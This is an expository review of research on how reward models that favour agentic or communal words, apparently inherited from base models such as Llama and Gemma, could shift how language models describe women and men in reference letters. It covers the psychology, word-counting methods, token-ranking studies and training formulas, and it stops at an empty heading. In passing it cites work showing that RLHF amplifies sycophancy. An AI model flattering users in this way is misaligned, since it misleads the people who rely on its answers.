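# Gendered consequences of reward models that favor agentic or communal language

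## Agentic and communal words, gender, and reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and training changes the language model so that its later answers score higher. Some reward models give high scores to what psychologists call agentic words, which are about achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom". Others favor communal words, which are about care and relationships, such as "love" and "friends". People tend to associate agentic traits with men and communal traits with women. Language models now write reference letters, staff evaluations and job advertisements. If training rewards one kind of wording, will models describe women and men differently, and will readers treat women and men differently as a result?

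It isn't obvious how rewarding agentic language would affect men and women differently. A model that learns to write "decisive" more often may write it more often about everybody, but a word that helps a man's application may help a woman's less, or even hurt it.

### Agency and communion

The terms agency and communion come from the psychologist David Bakan, who wrote in 1966 that agency stands for "the existence of an organism as an individual" and communion for the individual's participation in "some larger organism". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage. Andrea Abele and Bogdan Wojciszke later gave psychologists a more workable definition, in which agentic traits cover strivings to "expand the self" and attain one's goals, while communal traits cover strivings "to integrate the self into a larger social unit".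 *Communion and agency*, a study of Chinese social workers, reproduces both phrases. Put plainly, agency is concern with achieving individual goals, and communion is concern with forming and keeping relationships. Psychologists also call them "getting ahead" and "getting along", as *Self-compassion*, a 2025 paper on self-esteem, notes.

A writer can describe the same achievement in agentic or communal language. "She took charge of a failing clinic and turned it around in a year" is agentic. "She helped the staff of a failing clinic look after one another, and within a year they had turned it around" is communal. Both are compliments and could be true of the same person.

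Real letters differ in the same way. In *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2023) read nearly 4,000 letters for applicants to two master's programs and found two about the same woman. A man called her "diligent, well behaved and courteous", while a woman called her "very bold" and praised her for voicing her opinions without fear. Zhao and colleagues think the contrast may be partly due to the writers' genders, though two letters are too few to establish that.

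*Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* divides agency into competence ("smart") and assertiveness ("decisive"), and communion into warmth ("friendly") and morality ("honest"). The division within agency matters here because Americans' beliefs about gender and competence have changed a lot, while their beliefs about gender and assertiveness have hardly changed.

### The stereotypes and where they come from

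The best record of those beliefs is *Gender stereotypes have changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2020), which combined 16 nationally representative US polls of about 30,000 adults from 1946 to 2018. Pollsters asked whether a given trait was truer of women, truer of men or equally true of both. By 2018, 86% of respondents thought women and men were equally intelligent, 9% thought women were more intelligent and 5% thought men were, according to Eagly's account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The belief that men are more agentic (ambitious, aggressive, decisive) did not change over the period, while the belief that women are more communal (affectionate, compassionate, sensitive) grew. These are Americans' beliefs about women and men in general, and someone who holds them may still write about a particular colleague quite differently.

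Eagly's explanation is social role theory, which she proposed in 1987. People watch what others do, directly or through the media, and infer a trait that would produce the behavior, without giving much weight to circumstances. Someone who sees mothers caring for children concludes that women are kind. Since women and men have long filled different roles, people associate different traits with each. The theory fits the poll results reasonably well. Women now earn more degrees than men, but they work disproportionately in teaching, nursing and social work and still do most of the housework and childcare, while men hold most positions of leadership. However, this explains the results after the fact, and the polls alone cannot test the theory.

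Role congruity theory, which Eagly and Steven Karau set out in 2002, applies the same idea to evaluation. People expect women to be communal and leaders to be agentic. *Servant Leadership Through a Gendered Lens* summarizes the two kinds of prejudice that result from this mismatch. Evaluators assume that a woman lacks the assertiveness a leader needs. If she shows that assertiveness, they penalize her for breaking the expectation that women be warm, a reaction psychologists call backlash. A man who behaves the same way faces neither prejudice.

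Communal wording is not always the weaker choice, though. Eagly told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that jobs increasingly reward social skills, which makes women's reputation for communion an advantage outside leadership. But describing a role in more communal terms may not change who gets the job. *Emphasizing the Communal Demands of a Leader Role* (Nater, Eagly and colleagues, 2024) found that highlighting the communal side of a leadership position made the job interview less stressful for women but did not improve their performance in it.

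### How researchers count agentic and communal words

Most research on agentic and communal language relies on word lists. A researcher loads a list into a program such as Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which calculates the percentage of a text's words that appear on it. Two sets of lists recur in this field. In *The big two dictionaries*, Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019) built a 192-entry dictionary for agency and a 184-entry dictionary for communion, and checked both against people's ratings of texts. In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) collected 42 "masculine" and 40 "feminine" words and word stems, largely from earlier lists of agentic and communal traits. An asterisk after a stem means that any ending counts, so "lead*" covers "leads", "leader" and "leadership".

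This invented passage has 25 words: "Maria leads our busy night ward. She makes decisions quickly, supports junior nurses, and is the kind of manager who never avoids a hard case." Under the Gaucher list, "leads" and "decisions" are masculine, so the masculine score is 2 out of 25, or 8%. "Supports" and "kind" are feminine, so the feminine score is also 8% and the passage is balanced by this measure.

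Most readers would disagree. "Kind" here means "sort", so the true feminine score is 4%. The most agentic phrase in the passage, "never avoids a hard case", adds nothing to the score because none of its words is on the list. The two sentences about the failing clinic each score zero on both sides. Small errors like these matter because listed words are rare in ordinary text. In the 493 online job advertisements that Gaucher and colleagues sampled, masculine words made up 0.83% of all words and feminine words 0.63%. That is one or two words of each type in a 200-word advertisement, so one false match can double a score.

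Matching words by their stems also introduces errors. Christian and colleagues found that "win*" in the Big Two dictionary also matches "winter" and "wing", so they listed the plausible endings by hand instead. In German, compound nouns cause errors. Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, describe a tool that counts "Pflegefachkraft", a nursing professional, as communal because it contains the word for care and as agentic because it contains the word for strength. They ran four commercial and academic tools on about 160,000 German job advertisements. Although all four tools drew on the same psychological research, their results differed considerably.

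Word counts can also include words that describe a text's subject matter rather than the person. *Assessing Group-level Gender Bias in Professional Evaluations* (2022) examined written feedback on medical students. Words such as "families" and "kids", which LIWC-style counting files under a social and communal theme, appeared in 18.4% of comments about women and 8.3% of comments about men, an odds ratio of 0.40 (the odds for men divided by the odds for women). But one of the comments praised a student's "great proactive attitude" in dealing with "patients and their families", where "families" refers to the patients' relatives. The study found no significant difference between women and men in words that describe the student's own warmth, such as "kind" and "caring", and it did not find that assessors described women as less agentic.

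Both lists also mix assertiveness with competence, which is a weakness for studying gender. The masculine side of the Gaucher list has "dominant" and "aggress*", but also "intellect*", "analy*" and "compet*", which matches both "competitive" and "competent". Christian and colleagues' agency words include "skills" and "capability". Americans no longer see men as more competent than women, so a model that writes "capable" more often differs in its implications for gender from one that writes "dominant" more often, even if both get the same agency score.

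Some researchers have replaced word lists with classifiers, which are language models trained to evaluate whole sentences. The BERTAgent *Tutorial* shows that these scores depend on context. The classifier rates "hard working individual" at 0.44 for agency and "hardly working individual" at −0.57, and it gives a car that runs on gasoline "with lead" a score near zero. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, tested both methods on sentences with known labels. Word matching was right 46.65% of the time and their classifier 91.69%. That margin probably overstates the classifier's advantage somewhat, because its training and test sentences came from the same process, in which GPT-3.5 rewrote lines from biographies in an agentic and a communal version and two people checked the labels. The classifier also has only two labels, so it must label even a sentence giving someone's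 date of birth as agentic or communal.

With a classifier, a researcher can calculate an agency gap. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of student essays written with a model's help, gives each essay a score equal to its share of agentic sentences and defines the gap as

$$\Delta_{\text{agency}} = \bar{a}_{\text{male}} - \bar{a}_{\text{female}}$$

where each term is the average score of essays about men or about women. If essays about men average 0.70 and essays about women 0.60, the gap is 0.10. A positive number means that the writing follows the stereotype.

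### How a reward model trains a policy

Developers begin with a base model, a language model trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. To steer it toward answers that people like, they collect preference pairs, in which a judge reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The two collections that Christian and colleagues used hold about 77,000 and 850,000 pairs.

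The reward model is usually a language model too, altered to produce a single score. Training adjusts it to score the preferred answer in each pair above the other. In the standard method, the Bradley–Terry loss, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a judge would prefer one answer. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training changes the model a lot when it ranks a pair badly wrong, but hardly at all when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Once trained, the model can score any text, including text that no judge has seen.

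The pairs record which answer won but not why. If winning answers happen to contain more words like "achieve", the score for such words can rise even though no judge cared about them. The starting model also matters. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agentic words higher, and communal words lower, than those built on Google's Gemma.

Engineers call the language model that now learns from these scores the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as. Christian and colleagues give the result that this process approximates:

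$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp(\beta \cdot r(x,y))$$

Here *x* is the request and *y* is a possible answer. The answer's probability after training is its probability before training multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward *r*. β sets how strongly the reward affects the probability, and *Z* rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

Suppose a policy must choose between "leads the ward" and "supports the ward", and the reward makes the factor for "leads" three times as large as the factor for "supports". If the policy was equally likely to write either phrase before training, it will write "leads" 75% of the time afterward. If it wrote "leads" 20% of the time before training, it will do so about 43% of the time afterward. The same reward produces different results because training reweights the policy's existing probabilities. Some developers train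 the policy directly on preference pairs instead of using a separate reward model. The same formula describes the result, with a reward implied by the pairs.

### Three routes to a gendered consequence

Nothing in this procedure mentions gender, and a gendered result can still come about in three ways.

The policy may already write about women and men differently before the reward acts on it. Wan and Chang asked three chat models (ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Mistral) for biographies, professor reviews and reference letters, and found more agentic language about men in all of them, with a wider gap than in human writing. The comparison with human writing is weakest for letters, because they had no public collection of human-written ones and instead used letters that a model had written from detailed biographies. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and had already been trained to follow instructions,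 so the figures do not separate what the base models contributed from what came later. But if a policy starts with such a gap, even a reward whose preference is equally strong for text about women and men may narrow the gap, widen it or leave it much as it was, depending on where the two sides began and how strongly the reward influences the policy.

The reward may also depend on gender. A reward model reads the request together with the answer, so it could score "she is decisive" lower than "he is decisive" when everything else is the same. Such a gender-dependent preference could create an agency gap in a policy that began without one. Researchers can look for it with counterfactual pairs, two requests that differ only in the gender of the person named. A test that ranks single words without naming anyone, such as Christian and colleagues' test, cannot detect it.

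The inequality may also arise after the model has finished writing. Even if a policy produced identical letters for a woman and a man, readers could judge the two candidates differently, as role congruity theory predicts. *Gender stereotypes in leadership* cites studies in which people found agentic women leaders less likable and less hirable than men who behaved the same way. Communal wording carries a risk too, since Madera, Hebl and Martin found in 2009 that academic candidates whose letters emphasized communal traits were less likely to be hired.

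These effects can conflict. Rewarding agentic words might shrink the agency gap in a model's letters but also expose more women to backlash from readers. Someone who measured only the letters would see an improvement and miss the backlash.

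## Which reward models favor agentic words and which favor communal ones

The direct evidence on this question comes from a very simple test by one research group, based mainly at the University of Oxford. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had reward models score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Each model has a fixed list of them, with about 256,000 entries for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3. Scoring the whole list produces a complete ranking, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which words will matter. Most entries are poor answers, such as scraps of computer code, punctuation and fragments of words, so the top of the ranking is the most informative part.

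Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, ranked quite different words highest. The one built on Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to words like "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder" and "HOPE". The one built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. But "LOVE" came fourth on the Llama list, behind three spellings of "freedom", and "CONNECTION" came seventh.

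The contrast looks even smaller in the scores themselves. In the Llama-based model, "freedom" scored 3.36 and "LOVE" scored 3.25. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that 0.11-point lead means about a 53% chance that a judge would prefer "freedom". Lowercase "love" scored only 2.28, so putting the word in capitals changed the score about nine times as much as replacing "LOVE" with "freedom". The rankings are therefore sensitive to features unrelated to values, such as capitalization.

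The base model affects how a reward model ranks the vocabulary as a whole. Taken alone, it accounts for 27% of the variation in how closely pairs of reward models agree. Pairs also agree more when they perform about equally well on RewardBench, the public leaderboard from which the researchers drew their ten models. When Christian and colleagues put both factors into one regression in 2025, the coefficient was 0.05 for the base model and 0.69 for leaderboard position. That analysis covers the entire vocabulary, including junk tokens, so it is weak evidence about agentic and communal words in particular.

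### Ten reward models and 54 questions

In 2026 Christian and colleagues measured the pattern observed with "love" and "freedom", using 54 versions of the question. The 27 positive versions combine three adjectives ("best", "greatest", "most good"), three endings ("ever", "in the world", "of all time") and three ways of asking for a single word. The 27 negative versions replace the adjectives with "worst", "most bad" and "most terrible". The answers were words from the Big Two dictionary. The researchers report 263 words in the main text but describe a list of 162 nouns in an appendix. Of the ten reward models, four are based on Gemma 2 and six on a version of Llama 3.

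Each reward model scored every word as an answer to each question. The researchers then sorted the words by score and took the median rank of the agentic words and of the communal words. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words such as "success" and "skills" higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words such as "love" and "friends" lower.

The difference between the two families is statistically solid, but their values overlap a lot. The effect size, Cohen's d, was between 0.40 and 0.43, which psychologists usually call small to medium. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the values follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds a random value from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

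Word familiarity alone does not explain why Llama-based models score "success" highly. The 2025 study found that common words tend to get higher scores in most of the ten models, whatever the question. If "success" scored highly only because it is more familiar to Llama, it should also do better as an answer to "What is the worst thing ever?" But on the negative questions the pattern reversed, with the Llama-based models ranking communal words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranking agentic words higher. This is as expected if the scores reflect how good each kind of thing is supposed to be.

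Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis with a dictionary of moral words. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, so familiarity or some other quirk may explain those differences.

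### A relative difference

The ten highest-scoring answers from each model show that the reward models do not divide into Llama-based ones that favor agentic words and Gemma-based ones that favor communal words.

| Average over the models in each family | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communal words in the top ten | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agentic words in the top ten | 0 | 2.33 |
| Other words in the top ten | 5 | 4 |
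| Average position of the communal words | 2.88 | 3.75 |
| Average position of the agentic words | none present | 6.67 |

Communal words outnumber agentic words in both families, and in the Llama-based models they also rank higher. The Llama-based models favor agentic words only relative to the Gemma-based ones. A related test from 2025 gives the same impression. When Christian and colleagues had the reward models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from Wikipedia, "Unconditional love" came first for five of the ten models, at least three of them Llama-based.

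If a developer replaced a Gemma-based reward model with a Llama-based one, the new model would probably still favor communal answers to questions about what is good, but less strongly. This evidence therefore doesn't support predictions about gender that assume the change would push a policy toward agentic language outright.

The top ten matters more than the median rank for predicting what a policy will write, because words in the middle of the list will rarely appear. But it is a much smaller sample, so a single word moving in or out of each model's top ten would noticeably change the averages.

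The sample is also small, with only ten reward models, and two developers, Skywork and one other, made three each. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion, so differences between the two families in this comparison could partly reflect model size. The researchers' own training runs, described below, largely address this problem because they use two models of similar size.

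### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models inherit the difference, it should already exist in the language models that developers build them from. Christian and colleagues looked for it in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same 54 questions. Because language models don't produce reward scores, the researchers ranked words by the log probability each model assigned them as the next token. They compared 82 nouns that are single tokens in both models. Llama ranked the agentic nouns higher on the positive questions and Gemma ranked the communal ones higher, and the reverse was true on the negative questions. The pattern held in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions, so it originated before any training on human preferences, though this doesn't identify which pretraining texts produced it.

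They then described the difference between the two language models as if it were a reward. The previous section's formula for the trained policy also works backward. Take any two language models, call them model 1 and model 2, and ask what reward would turn model 1 into model 2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)}$$

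The term *c*(*x*) depends only on the request, so it is the same for every answer and does not affect the ranking. (The researchers write β where this rearrangement gives 1/β, but either constant only rescales the scores.) An answer has a high implicit reward if model 2 is much more likely to give it than model 1 is. This score can be calculated even if neither model was trained from the other.

Applied directly, the formula produces mostly noise. Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 40% of the time. The log ratio is log 8, or about 2.1. Now take a scrap of code to which Gemma gives a probability of one in a trillion and Llama one in a hundred million. Neither model would ever write it, yet its log ratio is about 9.2, more than four times as large. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average probability of the token under the two models. They call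 the result the mixture-weighted log ratio:

$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here *p* is the token's probability under the first model and *q* is its probability under the second. In the invented example, "Freedom" now scores about 0.47 and the scrap of code scores less than one ten-millionth.

To check that this score detects real changes in values, they trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive questions with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". They then compared the copy with the original on held-out questions. The ten words with the highest mixture-weighted log ratio were exactly the ten used in training. Several of the alternative scores they tried, including the plain log ratio, did worse.

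With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, the score ranked 85,517 tokens as answers to "the greatest thing ever". "Freedom" came first, and "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a piece of text formatting. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. The gap also tended to grow with model size. Against the same Llama model, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 with the smallest Gemma model to 0.83 with the middle one and 1.29 with the largest. These results make it unlikely that the difference is an accident of two small models, although the 21 comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same few models.

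The ranking also depends heavily on two words, "Freedom" and "Love". In the first comparison, "Love" scores −0.39, while the next real word on Gemma's side, "Hope", scores −0.05. Further down, the split between agentic and communal words is less clear: "Friend" appears sixth on Llama's side, and "Choice" appears on Gemma's side in the comparison with the middle-sized Gemma model. This is partly because the weighting gives most of the influence to answers the models actually produce. The ranking is good evidence that Llama tends to answer "Freedom" where Gemma tends to answer "Love", but the test on 82 nouns is better evidence about agentic and communal words in general.

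### Whether preference data removes the difference

Comparing finished reward models from different developers can't show whether their differences come from the base model or something else about their training. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and training settings for both. They did this with Skywork's 77,000 pairs and with samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a larger collection, Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 training steps, they saved a copy of the reward model and used it to score the whole vocabulary again.

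In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved copy. It narrowed over the first four copies, then stopped narrowing and persisted until training ended at step 9,578. Consistent with this, the Gemma-based model raised its ranking of "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". So the preference pairs pull both models toward some common ranking, mostly early in training.

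The amount of data mattered more than its source. With about 100,000 comparison pairs or more, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models largely disappeared. Taken by itself, this result is fairly reassuring, because 100,000 pairs is not an extraordinary number and a developer could avoid this particular inherited difference by collecting more comparisons.

Two further results make that advice less safe. The first is that two reward models from another group, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. These Generalizable Reward Models use a different training method, which keeps the part of the base model that generates text and adds a penalty for losing the ability to use it. This could easily preserve the base model's habits as well, an explanation the researchers suggest but did not test. The comparison therefore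 shows that a large gap can remain even after training on a lot of data, but it doesn't show whether the method is to blame.

In the second result, the reward model built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, favored communal words even more strongly than the one built on Gemma. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during the Skywork run and, if anything, widened, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs. If 100,000 pairs are enough for Llama and Gemma but not for Llama and Qwen, the figure shouldn't be used as a general threshold.

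Qwen's results also show that "communal" covers many kinds of words. At the start of training, its highest-scoring tokens included "Instruction", "Giving", "Learning" and "Understanding", and by the end they included "Create" and "help". Gemma's communal words are about affection, while several of Qwen's sound more like a patient teacher's. Reference letters using these two sets of words would leave different impressions, even though the dictionary might give both letters the same communal score.

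The training runs produced only one finished reward model for each combination of data and base model, so they don't show how much the gap would vary if someone repeated a run. The measurements during training use a single question, "the greatest thing ever". The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by keeping the base model's own parameters fixed and training a small set of additional ones. Training all the parameters might erase more of what the reward model inherits from its base model.

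### From "the greatest thing ever" to a reference letter

All of these results concern answers to a question about what is good or bad in the world, whereas a reference letter describes what a particular person is like at work. The words also differ in kind, since "freedom" and "love" are things that people value, while "assertive" and "warm" are traits. A person can consistently think that love is the greatest thing in the world and that a certain surgeon's best quality is her decisiveness. A reward model could likewise score "love" highly in one context and "decisive" highly in the other.

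The results depend heavily on the request. Replacing "greatest" with "worst" reversed which family ranked communal words higher, and asking for a letter about a job candidate changes much more than one adjective. A base model that leans toward communal values may also lean toward communal descriptions of people, since both tendencies presumably come from the same pretraining text. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the one-word test doesn't address it.

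Evidence on adjectives is limited. Christian and colleagues also reanalyzed their 2025 scores with the dictionary's verbs and adjectives included, and the differences pointed the same way, but they had only two questions, too few for a statistical test. The adjectives were also scored as answers to "What is the greatest thing ever?", where they are ungrammatical. Reward models penalize this surprisingly little (one ranked "miraculous" above "miracle"), which suggests that the score reflects a word's general associations more than its merit as a description of a person.

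Longer answers are harder to study because the number of possible answers grows rapidly with each added token. In 2025 Christian and colleagues used a search method that starts with filler text and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the reward. One of the best answers it found to "What is the best thing ever?" was near-gibberish that nobody would write in a letter, but it contained the phrase "authentic Love" and ended with "Cheers friend!" The researchers regard such results as preliminary evidence that the one-word findings extend to longer text. The results are weak evidence for a difference between model families, since the searches for two- and three-token answers used a single Gemma-based reward model.

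*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gives a better indication of what happens in ordinary text. The researchers tested five reward models, including newer ones built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 4,800 full-length answers to real users' requests. For each answer, they calculated how much more probable it was under one language model than under a panel of others, a measure closely related to the implicit reward described above. Answers more typical of a given language model received only slightly higher or lower rewards. The average correlation was around 0.1, or about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked the answers. For particular language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16%.

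The habits of particular language models still affect the rewards for full-length answers, even in newer reward models, but the effect is modest when an answer also has content to judge. A one-word answer has little to judge besides the word's associations, so the one-word test probably exaggerates how much those associations matter in a 300-word letter. However, Fein and colleagues did not measure agency or communion, and even a small effect on the reward could add up over a long training run.

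Human preference data may also lead reward models to favor different language in longer answers than the one-word results suggest. *HumT DumT* (2025) examined preference datasets with hundreds of thousands of samples and found that the answers people preferred sounded about 4% less human than the ones they rejected, and higher in status. "State your query", for example, sounds less human than "How can I help you?" Neither measure is the same as agency or communion, but the more human greeting is also more communal. A reward model trained on such data could rank "love" first among single words and still give a slightly higher score to the less warm of two letters.

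*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an independent test of the base model's influence. It appeared at around the same time but studied policies instead of reward models. The researchers gave language models short stories in which, for example, someone who has baked a bad cake asks an expert how it tasted. The model had to choose the expert's reply from eight options, such as "not amazing". From these choices the researchers estimated how much weight each model put on being informative, on making the listener feel good, and on appearing to strike a certain balance between honesty and kindness. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of two preference datasets with each of two training methods, and measured these weights throughout training.

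Their overall finding matches that of Christian and colleagues. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model generally had a more lasting effect than the choice of preference data. The data also shifted the results, and the set that stresses harmlessness led to more weight on the listener's feelings, but the two base models did not converge. The exception was training with a separate reward model, where all four combinations ended up at a similar projected balance between honesty and kindness.

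Qwen-based policies generally put less weight on the listener's feelings than Llama-based policies did, but in the one-word test, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 was much more communal than one built on Llama. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different sizes of Qwen and sparing someone's feelings about a cake is only one small part of communion. They do make it risky to label a base model "communal" and predict its reference letters from the label. Gender bias is similarly hard to predict, since *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found no shared direction of bias across reward models.

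The base models in the one-word test (Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) all date from 2024, and as of December 2026 it appears that no one has directly replicated the test on their successors. Outsiders also cannot run it on the private reward models behind the most widely used chatbots. The gap grows with model size, which gives some reason to think that newer and larger models would differ too, but a new generation has new pretraining data and could just as easily have the opposite preference.

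A more relevant experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could write several hundred reference letters, each in an agentic and a communal version with the same facts, and have reward models from several families score both versions as answers to a request for a letter. This would measure the preference in a setting where it might affect someone's career, and would show whether Llama-based models still score agentic wording higher than Gemma-based models do when the letter is about a nurse or an engineer.

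## How a preference for one kind of word changes what a model writes about women and men

Predicting what a model will write in reference letters about women and men requires knowing what the policy already writes about them, as well as how many more points the reward model gives a letter for "decisive" than for "supportive", because training reweights the policy's existing output. The effect can be calculated by hand using the standard theory of reward training.

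### What training aims for

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the goal of training, a high reward minus the penalty for straying, as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

As before, *x* is the request, *y* an answer and *r* the reward. π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy gives answer *y*, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is that probability under the starting policy. 𝔼 is the average over the answers the policy writes. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so a small β lets the policy move far from it to increase the reward.

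To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z* rescales the probabilities, as before. Solving this for *r* and substituting the result into the goal turns the goal into

$$\beta \log Z_x \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is best at zero, which it reaches only when π equals π*. So π* is the ideal outcome of training.

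Christian and colleagues write exp(β·*r*) in the version quoted earlier, so their β is the inverse of this one. Dividing by β lets it serve as a unit for differences in score. If one answer scores β higher than another, training multiplies the odds that the model gives the first rather than the second by *e*, or about 2.72.

### When the preference is the same for women and men

Take a single point in a letter where the policy writes either "led the team" or "supported the team". Let *p* be the starting probability of the agentic phrase, *p*′ its probability after training, and Δ the agentic phrase's reward advantage. Dividing one new probability by the other removes *Z*:

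$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right)$$

A uniform preference means that Δ is the same whether the letter is about a man or a woman. Both odds then grow by the same factor, so the percentages change but the odds ratio between men and women stays the same. In these invented cases, the reward advantage is one unit of β, first for the agentic phrase and then for the communal one.

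| Agentic phrase before training (men, women) | Odds ratio, before and after | After an agentic preference | After a communal preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 50% (gap 10 points) | 1.50 | 80%, 73% (gap 7) | 36%, 27% (gap 9) |
| 20%, 12% (gap 8 points) | 1.83 | 40%, 27% (gap 13) | 8%, 5% (gap 4) |
| 90%, 80% (gap 10 points) | 2.25 | 96%, 92% (gap 4) | 77%, 60% (gap 17) |

The same agentic preference narrows the gap in the first case and widens it in the second. A theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why. The paper is about flattery, but the theorem covers any feature that an answer either has or lacks. If *p* is the share of answers that have the feature before training, the change in that share contains the factor *p*(1−*p*), which is largest when *p* is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. In the second case the factor is 0.16 for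 men and about 0.11 for women, so the men's letters gain 20 points and the women's only 15.

For a fixed odds ratio, the gap is widest when the two percentages add up to 100%. In the second case, this happens when the advantage is about 1.7 units, with 57.5% for men and 42.5% for women. Increasing the reward for agentic language beyond that point narrows the gap.

A communal preference narrows the gap in the first two cases but widens it from 10 points to 17 in the third, even though it makes men's letters less stereotypical. So even if the one-word differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models carried over to letters, determining which family produces the smaller agency gap would also require the starting percentages.

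Researchers who measured only the percentage gap in the first case would conclude that training had reduced the bias, while those who measured only the odds ratio would conclude that the bias had not changed. The narrower gap matters to the candidates, because fewer women miss out on a phrase that a comparable man would have received. But the gap narrowed because of where the percentages started, and the same reward could widen it in a policy with different starting percentages.

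### When the preference depends on gender

If the agentic phrase has one reward advantage in letters about men and another in letters about women, the odds ratio changes:

$$\text{OR}' = \text{OR}\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{men}}-\Delta_{\text{women}}}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the policy starts by using the agentic phrase half the time for both men and women, and the reward favors that phrase by 0.15β for men and disfavors it by 0.15β for women. Training moves the rate to about 54% for men and 46% for women, and the odds ratio from 1 to 1.35. If the policy had started at 60% for men and 50% for women, the same reward would have widened the gap from 10 points to 17. A preference in the opposite direction can close a gap. If the reward disfavors the agentic phrase by about 0.2β for men and favors it by about 0.2β for women, those starting rates of 60% and 50% both become 55%.

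Some gender differences in reward don't change what the policy writes. If a reward model added a point to every letter about a man, whatever the letter said, the same factor would multiply every term in the formula, including *Z*, and cancel. The added point would still be a serious flaw if an employer used the scores to rank candidates.

The same is true of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero model. GRPO samples a group of answers to one request, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four letters about a man score 2, 3, 3 and 4, adding one point to each score also raises the average by one point, so the result for each letter stays the same.

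Standardization preserves a preference among the four letters. Suppose two of a man's letters are agentic and score 3.1, while the other two are communal and score 3.0. Their standardized scores are +1 and −1, so training makes the agentic letters more likely. If the scores are reversed for a woman, training makes her communal letters more likely. GRPO never compares the man's letters with the woman's, so nothing in the procedure counteracts the divergence. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* and report both kinds of gender difference in a widely used reward model.

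### When training pushes hard

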